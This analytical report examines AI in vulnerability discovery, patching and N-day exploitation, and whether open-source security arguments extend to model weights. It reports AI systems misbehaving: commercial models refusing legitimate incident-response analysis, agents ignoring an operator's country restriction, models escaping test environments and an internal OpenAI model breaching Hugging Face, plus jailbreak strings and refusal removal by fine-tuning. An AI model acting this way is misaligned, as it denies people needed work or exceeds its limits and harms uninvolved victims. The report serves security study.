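Around the same time, Garrity went through the public entries one by one in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories, but its ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws and had not changed in nearly three weeks. The FreeBSD flaw, the only CVE in Anthropic's original announcement, was missing. Anthropic had not published ten findings that were past its own 90-day deadline. In several cases the patch was older than Anthropic's report,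 so the maintainers had either found the flaw themselves or heard about it from someone else. Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidate flaws at the rate it was going, and he expected other people, including criminals, to find many of the same flaws in the meantime.

Anthropic has since addressed several of these complaints. The dashboard now includes the FreeBSD flaw and more than 90 other public CVE records, and counts a patch only if it came after the report. Anthropic has obtained 230 CVE numbers in total, and withholds the rest until the disclosure window closes or the CVE record is published.

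The ledger also offers a partial answer to Schneier. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the description is published, anyone can check whether the two match. They won't if Anthropic has changed even one word. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was real or serious. To judge that, outsiders still depend on the published details and on maintainers' patches.

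Schneier was right that maintainers had patched very little, but they have little time to write and release patches, which could explain this even if the data is sound.

### Why maintainers fall behind

Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. An attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw while a report waits, but sending reports faster than maintainers can read them doesn't get the flaws patched sooner.

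Bad reports take up time that maintainers need for good ones. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University who helped design a government contest for AI security tools, thinks those tools have done better than expected at finding and patching flaws. But he also calls many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk", according to NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*. Such reports led curl's developers to stop paying for bug reports in January.

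By June, more than 30 projects had joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet, in which paid security engineers check the AI's findings and work with maintainers on the fixes. The first 19 included curl. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) contrasts this help with just filing bug reports: "Anyone can file an issue, flex, and walk away." A checked report with a patch is much more useful to a maintainer than a report alone, though somebody on the project still has to decide whether to accept the patch.

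The decision to approve a change is hard to delegate. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, summarizes a warning from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. Most projects let anyone propose a change but allow only a small, trusted group to approve it. AI has made proposals easy to write, but the trusted group hasn't grown.

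There is also little money to hire more people to fix flaws. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, but the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in only $2.4 million. Anthropic's $1.5 million donation to Apache this year equals more than half of that income, but it would pay for perhaps a handful of experienced engineers for a year.

### Microsoft's record months

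Microsoft has full-time staff to fix its software, and it releases most of its security patches on the second Tuesday of each month. It fixed 206 flaws in June, a record at the time, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft discloses ‘the mother of all’ vulnerability loads, tripling June’s previous record* (2026). In July it fixed at least 570, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Ars Technica's *Why this month's Microsoft patch release is a doozy* (2026) reports about 620 fixes in August and about 972 in September, including 112 for critical flaws.

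Microsoft fixed almost 2,400 flaws in these four months, nearly twice the 1,245 it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. Microsoft credits AI for the increase. It had warned customers the week before the July release that MDASH, its own scanning system, would find a large number of flaws.

Microsoft publishes the number of flaws it has fixed but not the number it knows about, so comparing its 972 fixes in a month with the 629 in a year from Anthropic's reports doesn't show that closed software is doing better. If Microsoft knew of 1,000 flaws in September, it fixed nearly all of them, but if it knew of 10,000, it fixed fewer than one in ten. We can calculate a fix rate for Anthropic's reports only because Anthropic publishes the number that didn't lead to fixes as well as the number that did. The 629 also leaves out flaws that the same projects fixed after someone else reported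 them.

Sources count the fixes differently. CyberScoop's total for July is 622 rather than 570. Brian Krebs of Krebs on Security told a reader that he generally leaves out flaws in Chromium, the open-source browser code that Google develops and Microsoft uses in Edge. So the higher totals for Microsoft, a closed-source vendor, include some repairs to open-source code.

Anthropic has published a more direct comparison. In May it reported that business customers had used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the tool's launch. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic's explanation is that the businesses were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually need a volunteer and have to go through coordinated disclosure. That is plausible, but the 2,100 figure comes from the company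 that sells the tool, and again nobody has published how many flaws the businesses found but did not fix.

### Can AI write the fixes?

If people are the bottleneck, the obvious remedy is to have AI write the patches too. OpenAI's run on Linux produced a proposed patch for each of the 948 flaws it found. Two groups have published very different figures for the quality of such patches.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports pessimistic results. Researchers at the password-manager company had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six recent flaws, including Copy Fail. They threw out 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the real fix. Of the rest, 26.0% removed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered. Another 20.1% removed it but altered the program's behavior, for example by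 rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet deliberately chose hard cases for the experiment. Their original paper, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, explains that they picked only serious flaws whose real fixes had to change several files, functions or code paths. They also chose flaws disclosed between late March and mid-May, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

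*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) summarizes a rebuttal that Trail of Bits published in September. Some prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to run tests, and the models had not used their highest reasoning settings. Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit that came with the task, but warned that this figure greatly overstates how many patches fully fixed the flaw.

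The wrong instructions mattered less than one might expect. When 1Password's researchers gave the models only correct guidance, the success rate rose from 26% to 31%, and with wrong guidance it was 15%. The ban on testing and the lower settings may have lowered the rate more, but most of the gap between 26% and 86% comes from the two groups measuring different things, since a patch can stop one particular attack and still leave the flaw open to a slightly different one.

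*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. The mruby compiler translates each Ruby program into simpler instructions, which a virtual machine then runs. When a call passes 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. Because of one wrong number, it sometimes passed 15 arguments without packing them. The virtual machine then treated the first argument as a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

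The developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first argument was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but other parts of the virtual machine read arguments in the same way and had no such check. And if the first argument was a list, the program still used its contents as though they were all the arguments, giving a wrong answer with no warning.

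Shen and colleagues built a test to catch patches like this. It has 213 flaws from 32 C and C++ projects, all chosen because the mistake is not where the program crashes. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, because on an older test about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely matched the developers' own, probably from memory. For each flaw, they used fuzzing to generate more inputs that caused the same crash, and harmless inputs that the program should still handle correctly. A patch had to handle all these inputs and pass the project's own tests.

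| Agent and model | Blocks the supplied exploit | Blocks the variants too | Keeps normal behavior | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

The same patches therefore score 97% or 59%, depending on what counts as a fix. If a maintainer accepted all of the best agent's patches that blocked the supplied exploit, about four in ten of them would be bad. The exploit test also doesn't show most of the progress between models. The older GPT-5 blocks the exploit almost as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its patches are correct much less often.

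Raising the budget fivefold barely improved the results, and 67 of the 213 tasks were not solved by any of the eleven agents.

Both experiments used harder flaws than a maintainer typically sees. On 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, wrote correct patches for about 52%. By early 2026 the best agents reached about 71%, according to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). Those flaws were meant to cover a range of projects and flaw types, so 71% is probably nearer to what a maintainer could have expected from a good agent at the time, though newer models should do better.

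### How far to trust the 26%

Another weakness of 1Password's figure is that the two models graded the patches. The flyingpenguin blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) points out that the paper itself reports that the automated grades agreed with human reviewers only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, 248 patches repeated a small mistake from the Linux developers' first fix, and the graders detected it in 24 of them.

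These errors make the models look better than they were, although the post's title calls the report false. If the graders missed defects, the true share of clean fixes on these tasks was below 26%. Trail of Bits' objections would mean the models can do better than they did in the test, since better prompts and settings would have produced better patches. Nobody has rerun the experiment with both problems corrected, so the 26% suggests that models often fail at complicated repairs but doesn't reliably measure how often.

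Both sides have a stake in the question. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and that all three of FLAWED's authors had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits. Hussain also used to work at Trail of Bits, and she thinks FLAWED falls well short of its own stated standards. PatchBench is the better evidence because its checks run the patched program instead of relying on a model's opinion of it.

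The most important omission from the 1Password experiment is a comparison with human developers. Flyingpenguin observes that the Linux developers' own first fix for Copy Fail contained a mistake, which they corrected in their next change. A 59% success rate would look better if experienced developers working on unfamiliar code managed only 70%.

Someone still has to tell the good patches from the bad. 1Password's researchers paid between $2 and $3 for each attempt, including the automated checks, so anyone can produce thousands of patches. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that for a complicated flaw, a reviewer who understands the code well enough to judge a patch could have written one. If so, AI saves maintainers little time on the flaws that take longest to fix. It should save much more on simple flaws like the one in FreeBSD, where the fix is to add a missing length check and a reviewer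 can quickly see that it is right.

Some repairs also depend on knowledge that isn't in the code. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, separates flaws that anyone can recognize from those that people can recognize only if they know what the software is for and who should be allowed to do what. A model can detect that a program writes past the end of a buffer, but the people who run the product have to decide whether a team leader should be able to read a colleague's calendar.

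### Openness or paid staff?

The evidence here suggests that whether a program's flaws get fixed depends more on how many people are paid to fix them than on whether its source is public. Firefox is open source, and Mozilla's paid engineers fixed 423 security bugs in it in one month. Microsoft's paid engineers also fix hundreds of flaws a month in its closed code. The projects that fall behind are mostly maintained by a few people in their spare time. Cal.com, a company with a small team, also had unfixed reports from Strix when it closed its code.

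Having enough staff doesn't ensure that flaws get fixed, because employers decide what their staff work on. Microsoft had plenty of engineers, yet Schryen found that it had left two thirds of the published flaws in Internet Explorer 7 unpatched. In Project Zero's figures, Linux developers, many of whom work for companies that depend on Linux, took less than a third as long as Microsoft to fix bugs.

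Openness affects who can fix flaws, since outsiders can usually send fixes only for public code, as Trail of Bits' engineers did at curl. But public code also attracts more reports, including duplicates and junk, and a project without paid staff has to deal with those before it benefits from the help.

Small closed-source companies don't publish their backlogs of unfixed flaws, so they can't be compared with overloaded volunteer projects on this point. Closing the code would spare a volunteer team some incoming reports, but it wouldn't give the team more time to fix the flaws it already knows about.

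## How fast public fixes are turned into attacks

When developers fix a flaw, an attacker can find it by comparing the old version of the program with the new one and working out what the change prevents. FreeBSD's fix added a check that the data being copied would fit, so anyone reading it could tell what had gone wrong without the check. Once the fix is public, the flaw is an N-day, and the attacker tries to finish an exploit before owners update their machines.

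How much attackers learn about a fix, and when, depends on how the software reaches its users. Open-source developers often put the fix in a public repository, where anyone can read the changed lines, days or weeks before they release a version that contains it. A company that ships closed software publishes only a new binary, which attackers get at the same time as customers. To find the flaw, they have to compare the binary's machine instructions with those of the old version. The owner of a hosted service installs the fix on its own machines, which protects all its customers from the flaw at once.

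### Exploits built from fixes

Comparing versions used to be slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Mandiant studied 25 N-days in 2020 and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. Anthropic has now tested how much AI shortens this work on Linux, Firefox and Windows.

For the Linux test, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and, for each, tried to write a program that would give an ordinary user administrator control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The team described two of the successful attempts in detail. One took half a day and cost under $1,000. The other, which required a second flaw, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A skilled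 researcher would have needed days or weeks for each.

These two were the team's best demonstrations, so their costs aren't averages. Both depend on a permission that most hardened machines switch off. Because the fixes were more than a year old, the model's training data might have included descriptions of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, since the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws.

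Xiao and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 18 newer fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. They gave the model the changed lines and a copy of the program from before and after each fix, but not the official advisories or the tests that Mozilla's developers had written. The model crashed the old version through 14 of the flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It turned eight into working exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Firefox users would have had to wait another 18 days for the version that fixed that flaw.

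A real attacker would have a harder time. Xiao and colleagues had already separated the security fixes from ordinary changes to Firefox, and they told the model how severe Mozilla considered each flaw. They also tested the JavaScript engine by itself, so an attacker would still need another flaw to escape the browser's sandbox.

The Windows test covered 21 kernel flaws that Microsoft fixed in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The model had the old and new binaries, Microsoft's public function names, a list of the changed functions, and the short notice that Microsoft publishes with each fix. It used 18 of the flaws to crash Windows within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It then used eight of them to take full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. None of the other models tested took full control with any of the flaws.

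| | Linux | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model received | CVE number and the public fix | Changed lines of source code | Old and new binaries, with function names |
| Flaws it tried to exploit | 40, chosen from 100 | 18 | 21 |
| Working exploits | More than 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Time between public fix and release | Not measured | 19 days (median) | None |

The model exploited 44% of the Firefox flaws and 38% of the Windows flaws, so a vendor that publishes a fix only as a binary can no longer count on weeks of safety. Taking over a JavaScript engine and taking over an operating system are different tasks, so source code may still help an attacker even though the rates are similar.

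The timing matters more. Attackers could have studied the Firefox fixes for a median of 19 days before any ordinary user could install them, whereas Microsoft's customers could start updating as soon as attackers could start work. The Firefox delay is much longer than the three-day head start Ransbotham found in attacks on open-source flaws in the late 2000s, though he measured when attacks began and Xiao and colleagues measured when they became possible.

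Microsoft also forecasts which flaws attackers will exploit, and its customers use those forecasts to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 13 of those 14, and took full control with one from the "unlikely" group. Xiao and colleagues think the ratings assume a human attacker and may have to change.

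### Fixes that never reach a release

Sometimes a fix is public but no release containing it is coming. Many projects support several versions at once, because users can't always move to the newest. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which developers keep a separate branch of the code for each old version and copy security fixes to it, which is called backporting.

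If maintainers fix a flaw in the main code but forget to backport the fix to the released version, attackers can read the fix but people running that version can't install it. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, calls this a backport gap. He has been scanning public projects for such gaps and told the podcast host Josh Bressers that his results were "in the thousands" (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*), though this is his own informal count. Some of the gaps may be harmless, for instance where the older version never contained the flaw, but Nisimi says they include serious vulnerabilities in popular projects.

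Bressers suggested that maintainers might not have realized they were fixing a security problem. Nisimi found that they usually had, because the note attached to the change often cites the project's own security advisory. These citations also make missing backports easy to find. He blames the missing backports on manual work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams would rather write features than automate their releases. Some projects have a label meant to start the backport but never use it.

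A closed-source vendor can also fix its newest product and forget an older one, but outsiders would have to compare binaries to notice. But maintainers of a public project can run the same search as attackers, or a volunteer can run it for them. Backporting an existing fix should take much less effort than clearing the backlog of unfixed flaws.

### Why the average time to attack is below zero

Google's Mandiant publishes the best-known measure of how soon attacks begin. Its average time to exploit was 63 days in 2018–19, 44 in 2020–21, 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023, according to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article from the investment firm a16z (Ezra and Zhang, 2026). The average fell to minus one day in 2024, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports, and to an estimated minus seven in 2025.

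A negative average means that, on average, attacks began before there was a fix. This mostly reflects zero-days, which are flaws exploited before a fix exists, rather than attackers getting faster at reading fixes. Suppose attackers exploit two flaws three days after the fix and a third flaw 27 days before it. The average is minus seven days, although two of the three attacks came after the fix. The same flaw can also be exploited both before and after its fix. In 2025, at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the company had patched it, and three more used it afterwards.

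AI can't explain most of this decline. Ezra and Zhang point out that the average fell below zero before AI agents could run attacks, because state hackers and ransomware gangs were already breaking into internet-facing equipment through zero-days. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI" and says most still came from ordinary human and organizational failures (Kutscher, 2026).

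Counts of exploited flaws are a better guide to N-days, and they are rising. The security company Rapid7 (2026) confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, twice as many as the year before. Google Threat Intelligence Group, using its own definition, counted 127 exploited flaws for 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Its report, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), attributes the increase to attackers quickly weaponizing dangerous flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days.

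That is about 18 exploited flaws a month, up from 11. But the number of flaws disclosed each month also doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, so attackers may not be exploiting a larger share of them than before. As for the cause, Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote Google's report, said only that it was "possible" that attackers found it easier to have AI analyze fixes than to look for new zero-days, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

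### How long owners take to update

How fast attackers can develop an exploit matters only in comparison with how fast owners install updates. Even known exploited flaws, which owners have the most reason to fix quickly, take a median of 87 days to patch, according to a study by the credit-rating company Moody's that Poireault (2026) describes in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

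Owners can act much faster when a flaw makes the news. On 21 October 2026, two serious flaws became public in PHP, the open-source language behind about 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026) tracked the response among organizations that the cloud security company Wiz monitors. Within a week, the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67%, and the number of organizations with at least one such machine fell by about 48%. An organization is included in the second count until it has dealt with its last such machine. Some of the drop came from owners taking machines offline or restricting access to them rather than patching. The average owner probably responded more slowly than those in Wiz's data, because organizations that use a security monitoring service are likely to follow such news more closely.

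Automatic updating is quicker but still takes days. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's computers and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider that fast for the industry. An attacker who builds an exploit in a day would still find many of those computers vulnerable.

Slow updates caused serious damage even when exploits were scarce. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry worm in March 2017, and an exploit written by the US National Security Agency leaked a month later. WannaCry struck 59 days after the fix and disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. Attackers now no longer have to wait for an exploit to leak.

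Many organizations decide what to patch first by checking the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, a US government catalog of flaws that attackers are already using. That makes sense if most flaws never get exploited and the first victims are few. Jen Easterly, who used to run the agency that maintains the list, warns that for widely used internet-facing products, the time defenders can wait for confirmed attacks "is shrinking" (Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026)).

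### Attacks on record

The clearest case of AI turning published flaws into break-ins is an attack on PaperCut, a proprietary print-management program that many schools and offices use. Ezra and Zhang summarize an investigation by the security company GreyNoise. On 31 August 2026, one person set a few hundred AI agents to work on two PaperCut flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents took under four hours to build a test lab, write exploits, get a list of targets from an internet scanning service and break into the first victim. When the full campaign began the next morning, the agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

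The operator used a cheap open-weight model rather than a restricted one such as Mythos Preview. The agents ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries, so the attack spread further than the operator intended. PaperCut isn't open source, but that didn't protect its users.

Google had reported an earlier case in May, which it called the first known case of an attacker using an AI-developed zero-day exploit. The attacker planned to use it against many targets, but Google disrupted the campaign before it started, according to *Microsoft Patch Tuesday on Pace to Break Annual Vulnerability Record* (Security Boulevard, 2026). In November, Google found an AI framework built to analyze patches and generate exploits from them, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026). Finding such a tool doesn't by itself show that anyone has used it to break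 into a system.

It is less clear whether AI played a part in the attacks on PHP in October. News of the flaws leaked early, and Amazon's decoy servers recorded the first attempts 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official announcement. Ezra and Zhang report that successful break-ins followed within three days. Shriki and colleagues saw only a few attempts in the first week, none of them successful, though some of Wiz's partners had privately built working exploits. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, made the general observation that AI makes it easier to turn a fix into an exploit, but this doesn't show that AI wrote the exploits Amazon saw.

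### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August, four days before the PaperCut attack, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter calling for collective action on cyber defense. "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," they wrote (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). The letter came amid concern about AI models that had escaped from test environments and breached several organizations.

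The letter's signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, as models around the world improved (Alger, 2026, *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI’s Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense*). Ars Technica read the letter as a warning that the time available for patching is shrinking.

This forecast comes from companies that know the models well but also sell AI and security products. Anthropic's tests support the part about shorter patching time, because they measured how quickly a model can build an exploit. They are weaker evidence of how common attacks will become. An attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and Xiao and colleagues left those steps out. The PaperCut campaign fits the forecast and shows that agents can handle at least some of those steps, but one campaign doesn't show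 that such attacks are now widespread.

### Hiding the fix or hurrying it

An open-source project can deny attackers a head start by preparing the fix in a private branch and publishing it only on release day. PHP's old status page, *Security issues*, lists fixes waiting in a separate security repository until developers merged them into the public code. It also marks fixes that still needed porting to another version, a simple way to prevent backport gaps.

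The drawback of a private branch is that fewer people can check the fix before users depend on it, and fixes that look right are often wrong, as PatchBench showed for patches written by AI. The project also has to choose which outsiders to trust. Linux distributions need the fix early to release it the same day, but everyone who knows about it might leak it. Still, a private branch hides one change for a few days or weeks, whereas Cal.com hid its whole production code indefinitely. If the worry is that attackers read fixes, a private branch deals with most of that while giving up much less openness.

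A company that hosts its own open-source software can install a fix on its servers before publishing the changed code, so attackers who read the fix can't use it against the hosted service. Cal.com could have protected its hosted customers from N-day attacks this way without closing its source code. People who run their own copies would still have to update quickly, as the owners of Ghost sites found out.

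Flaws are getting harder to keep secret until they are fixed. Coordinated disclosure depends on an embargo, in which the few people who know about a flaw keep quiet. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that his AI agents could locate a flaw well before the public patch, even though he knew only roughly what it was about. A vague remark on a mailing list can now reveal nearly as much as a report. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Madhavapeddy and also Willison, who concludes that current embargo practices in open source are no longer suitable.

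Shorter embargoes leave less time for rumors to spread and don't reduce openness, since users hear about the flaw sooner, but they also leave less time to prepare. Some Linux distributions hadn't shipped the fix for Copy Fail four weeks after it was ready, and a one-week embargo would have exposed their users earlier unless it also made the distributions faster. Temporarily withholding the technical write-up after the fix is out, as Anthropic does, probably gives less protection than it used to. In the Firefox test, the model built eight exploits without ever seeing the advisories.

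The remaining delay is between release and installation. Mozilla now releases the small updates between major versions roughly weekly instead of monthly, and Oracle now patches critical flaws monthly instead of quarterly. Carlini and colleagues urge owners to turn on automatic updates wherever they can, and vendors to make fixes that install without a restart.

But an organization that installs every release within hours also installs malicious ones. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* warns about this after several large attacks in which criminals added malicious code to popular libraries. Half of the organizations it studied were using some libraries within a day of their release. Waiting a few days gives others time to notice a malicious release, but it also gives attackers time to exploit the bugs that a genuine release fixed. Installing only security fixes immediately would help if projects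 released them separately from other changes, although a criminal who has taken over a project can call any release a security fix.

Fast automatic updates also remove one of the benefits of public code. Hoepman and Jacobs valued openness partly because users could inspect what they run, but users don't inspect updates that install automatically overnight. They would have to rely on others to read the changes.

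Some devices will stay exposed whatever the release schedule. Hospitals can't restart medical equipment at will, factories plan their maintenance far ahead, and manufacturers stop supporting old products. This autumn, attackers used weaknesses that had been public for months to get into supermarket refrigeration controllers that no longer receive updates. For such systems, Xiao and colleagues put more hope in preventing flaws than in patching them. They favor moving critical code to languages like Rust that rule out most memory errors. This will protect new equipment long before it protects the controllers already in use.

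## Whether the open-source security argument applies to model weights

AI developers also have to decide what to publish. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models as hosted services. Other companies publish the weights, so anyone can download, modify and run the models.

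Supporters of open-weight models often cite open-source software as a precedent. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 235 signatories, as counted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), argue that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may work the same way.

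Publishing a model could make the model itself safer, give attackers a tool to use against other people, and give defenders the same tool. The argument over source code has mostly been about whether publishing code makes that code safer.

### Does publishing a model make it safer?

The FreeBSD flaw was a missing length check, and anyone who read that function closely enough could have noticed it. By contrast, nobody can tell by reading Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters whether the model will help a stranger write an exploit. In this respect, weights are more like a binary without a good decompiler than like source code. Researchers are trying to work out what the parameters do, but people still find most of a model's faults by running it.

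In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the fullest early case against publishing the weights of the most capable models. They accept that openness usually helps the defenders of software. They test whether this carries over to AI with five questions from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether each side can understand and use it, how many extra people would work on defenses, whether a good fix exists, and whether the fix will reach everyone who needs it.

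Seger and colleagues thought there was a good case for publication in software, because patches are fairly easy to write, usually solve the whole problem, and spread through automatic updates. For highly capable models, they tentatively concluded that publication favors attackers.

The contrast between fixing software and fixing models now looks too favorable to software, since many maintainers are far behind on fixes and many owners take months to install them. But the two still differ, because a correct length check permanently closes the security hole in FreeBSD, whereas training a model to refuse a harmful request only makes a harmful answer less likely. Somebody may still find a wording that gets around the training.

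Nobody can recall published source code either, as Cal.com found. But people who run old software have a reason to update it, because its flaws put them at risk. Seger and colleagues point out that a safety update to a model often removes one of the model's abilities. A criminal who downloaded a model to write exploits has no reason to install an update that stops it from writing them.

The same difference appears when people modify their copies. Someone who deletes the length check from their own copy of FreeBSD mainly endangers their own server, but someone who removes a model's safeguards gets a tool for attacking others. Users could disable the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Removing refusals trained into the weights takes more work, because the user has to fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples. That still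 costs far less than building a model from scratch.

Published weights can also expose weaknesses in other models. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The method also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Attackers could have used this discovery, but so could the companies that needed to fix the weakness. Those companies got it from outsiders who had weights to experiment on.

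### What outsiders can do with the weights

Outsiders learn little by reading model weights, but they can learn a lot by experimenting with them. They can test a downloaded model as often as they like, fine-tune it to see how its behavior might change, and publish the results without asking its developer. The Decoder reports that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 together and found that it helped with exploit development and offensive operations "without pushback", a finding that anyone with enough computing power can check.

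The company behind a hosted model decides who may test it and how. Seger and colleagues suggest ways to get some of the benefits of openness without releasing weights, such as access for outside auditors, research interfaces that allow fine-tuning, and rewards for people who report safety failures. They admit that a company might pick a friendly auditor. Independent testing is therefore an advantage of open weights, but the developer can't use the results to repair copies already downloaded.

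Open weights also make research easier to reproduce. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. A researcher who keeps a copy of the weights can rerun the experiment years later. Without the training data, though, researchers can't properly check whether a model had memorized the material it was tested on.

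The third advantage is independence from suppliers, and here the comparison with software works well. Public code let OSERA's banks repair old libraries without a vendor's permission, and a company with its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever the developer decides. Such independence became a pressing concern in June 2026, when the American government and Anthropic both restricted access to advanced models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* describes businesses and governments hurrying to secure AI "that no one else can terminate".

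Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for Kimi K3, so a small organization would have to rent them or pay a hosting company. It would still depend on a supplier but could switch to another that offers the same model.

### A tool for attacking other people

Attackers can use FreeBSD's source code mainly against FreeBSD, but they can use a model that finds flaws against any software they can obtain. Most of the people the model puts at risk therefore never chose to use it. The schools that lost control of their print servers in the PaperCut attacks had no say in whether someone published the weights of the model the attacker used. Software flaws can also hurt people who don't run the software, as the wolfSSL flaw could have hurt a bank's customers, but those who do run it can at least patch or replace it.

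Open-source attack software is a closer precedent. Metasploit, a free framework for testing whether attacks work, has been available to both criminals and defenders for many years. Security professionals generally accept this, because they need to test their own systems and capable attackers would have similar tools anyway. An AI agent can do more by itself than Metasploit can. The PaperCut agents did work that used to take a person with some skill.

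Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent misuse. The company that hosts it can watch for abuse and ban users, but as Kapoor and colleagues note, looking for vulnerabilities isn't necessarily misuse. A defender and a criminal looking for flaws in the same program may send the same request, so the company has to guess the user's intent.

### A tool for defenders

Companies that control access to their models sometimes block legitimate defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the staff first tried commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model,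 on their own machines, without sending any of the evidence outside the company.

The intruder was an internal research model that OpenAI had been testing with reduced safeguards, so a closed model did the damage and an open one helped with the defense. Commey warns against concluding too much from one incident. Hosting companies could also solve the problem by giving verified emergency responders a version of their models with fewer refusals.

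Commey's broader argument is that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. A state agency might steal the weights, use a foreign model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small team of maintainers may have none of these options. In Commey's model, if a group takes T years on average to find a substitute, the share still without one after t years is:

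e^(−t/T)

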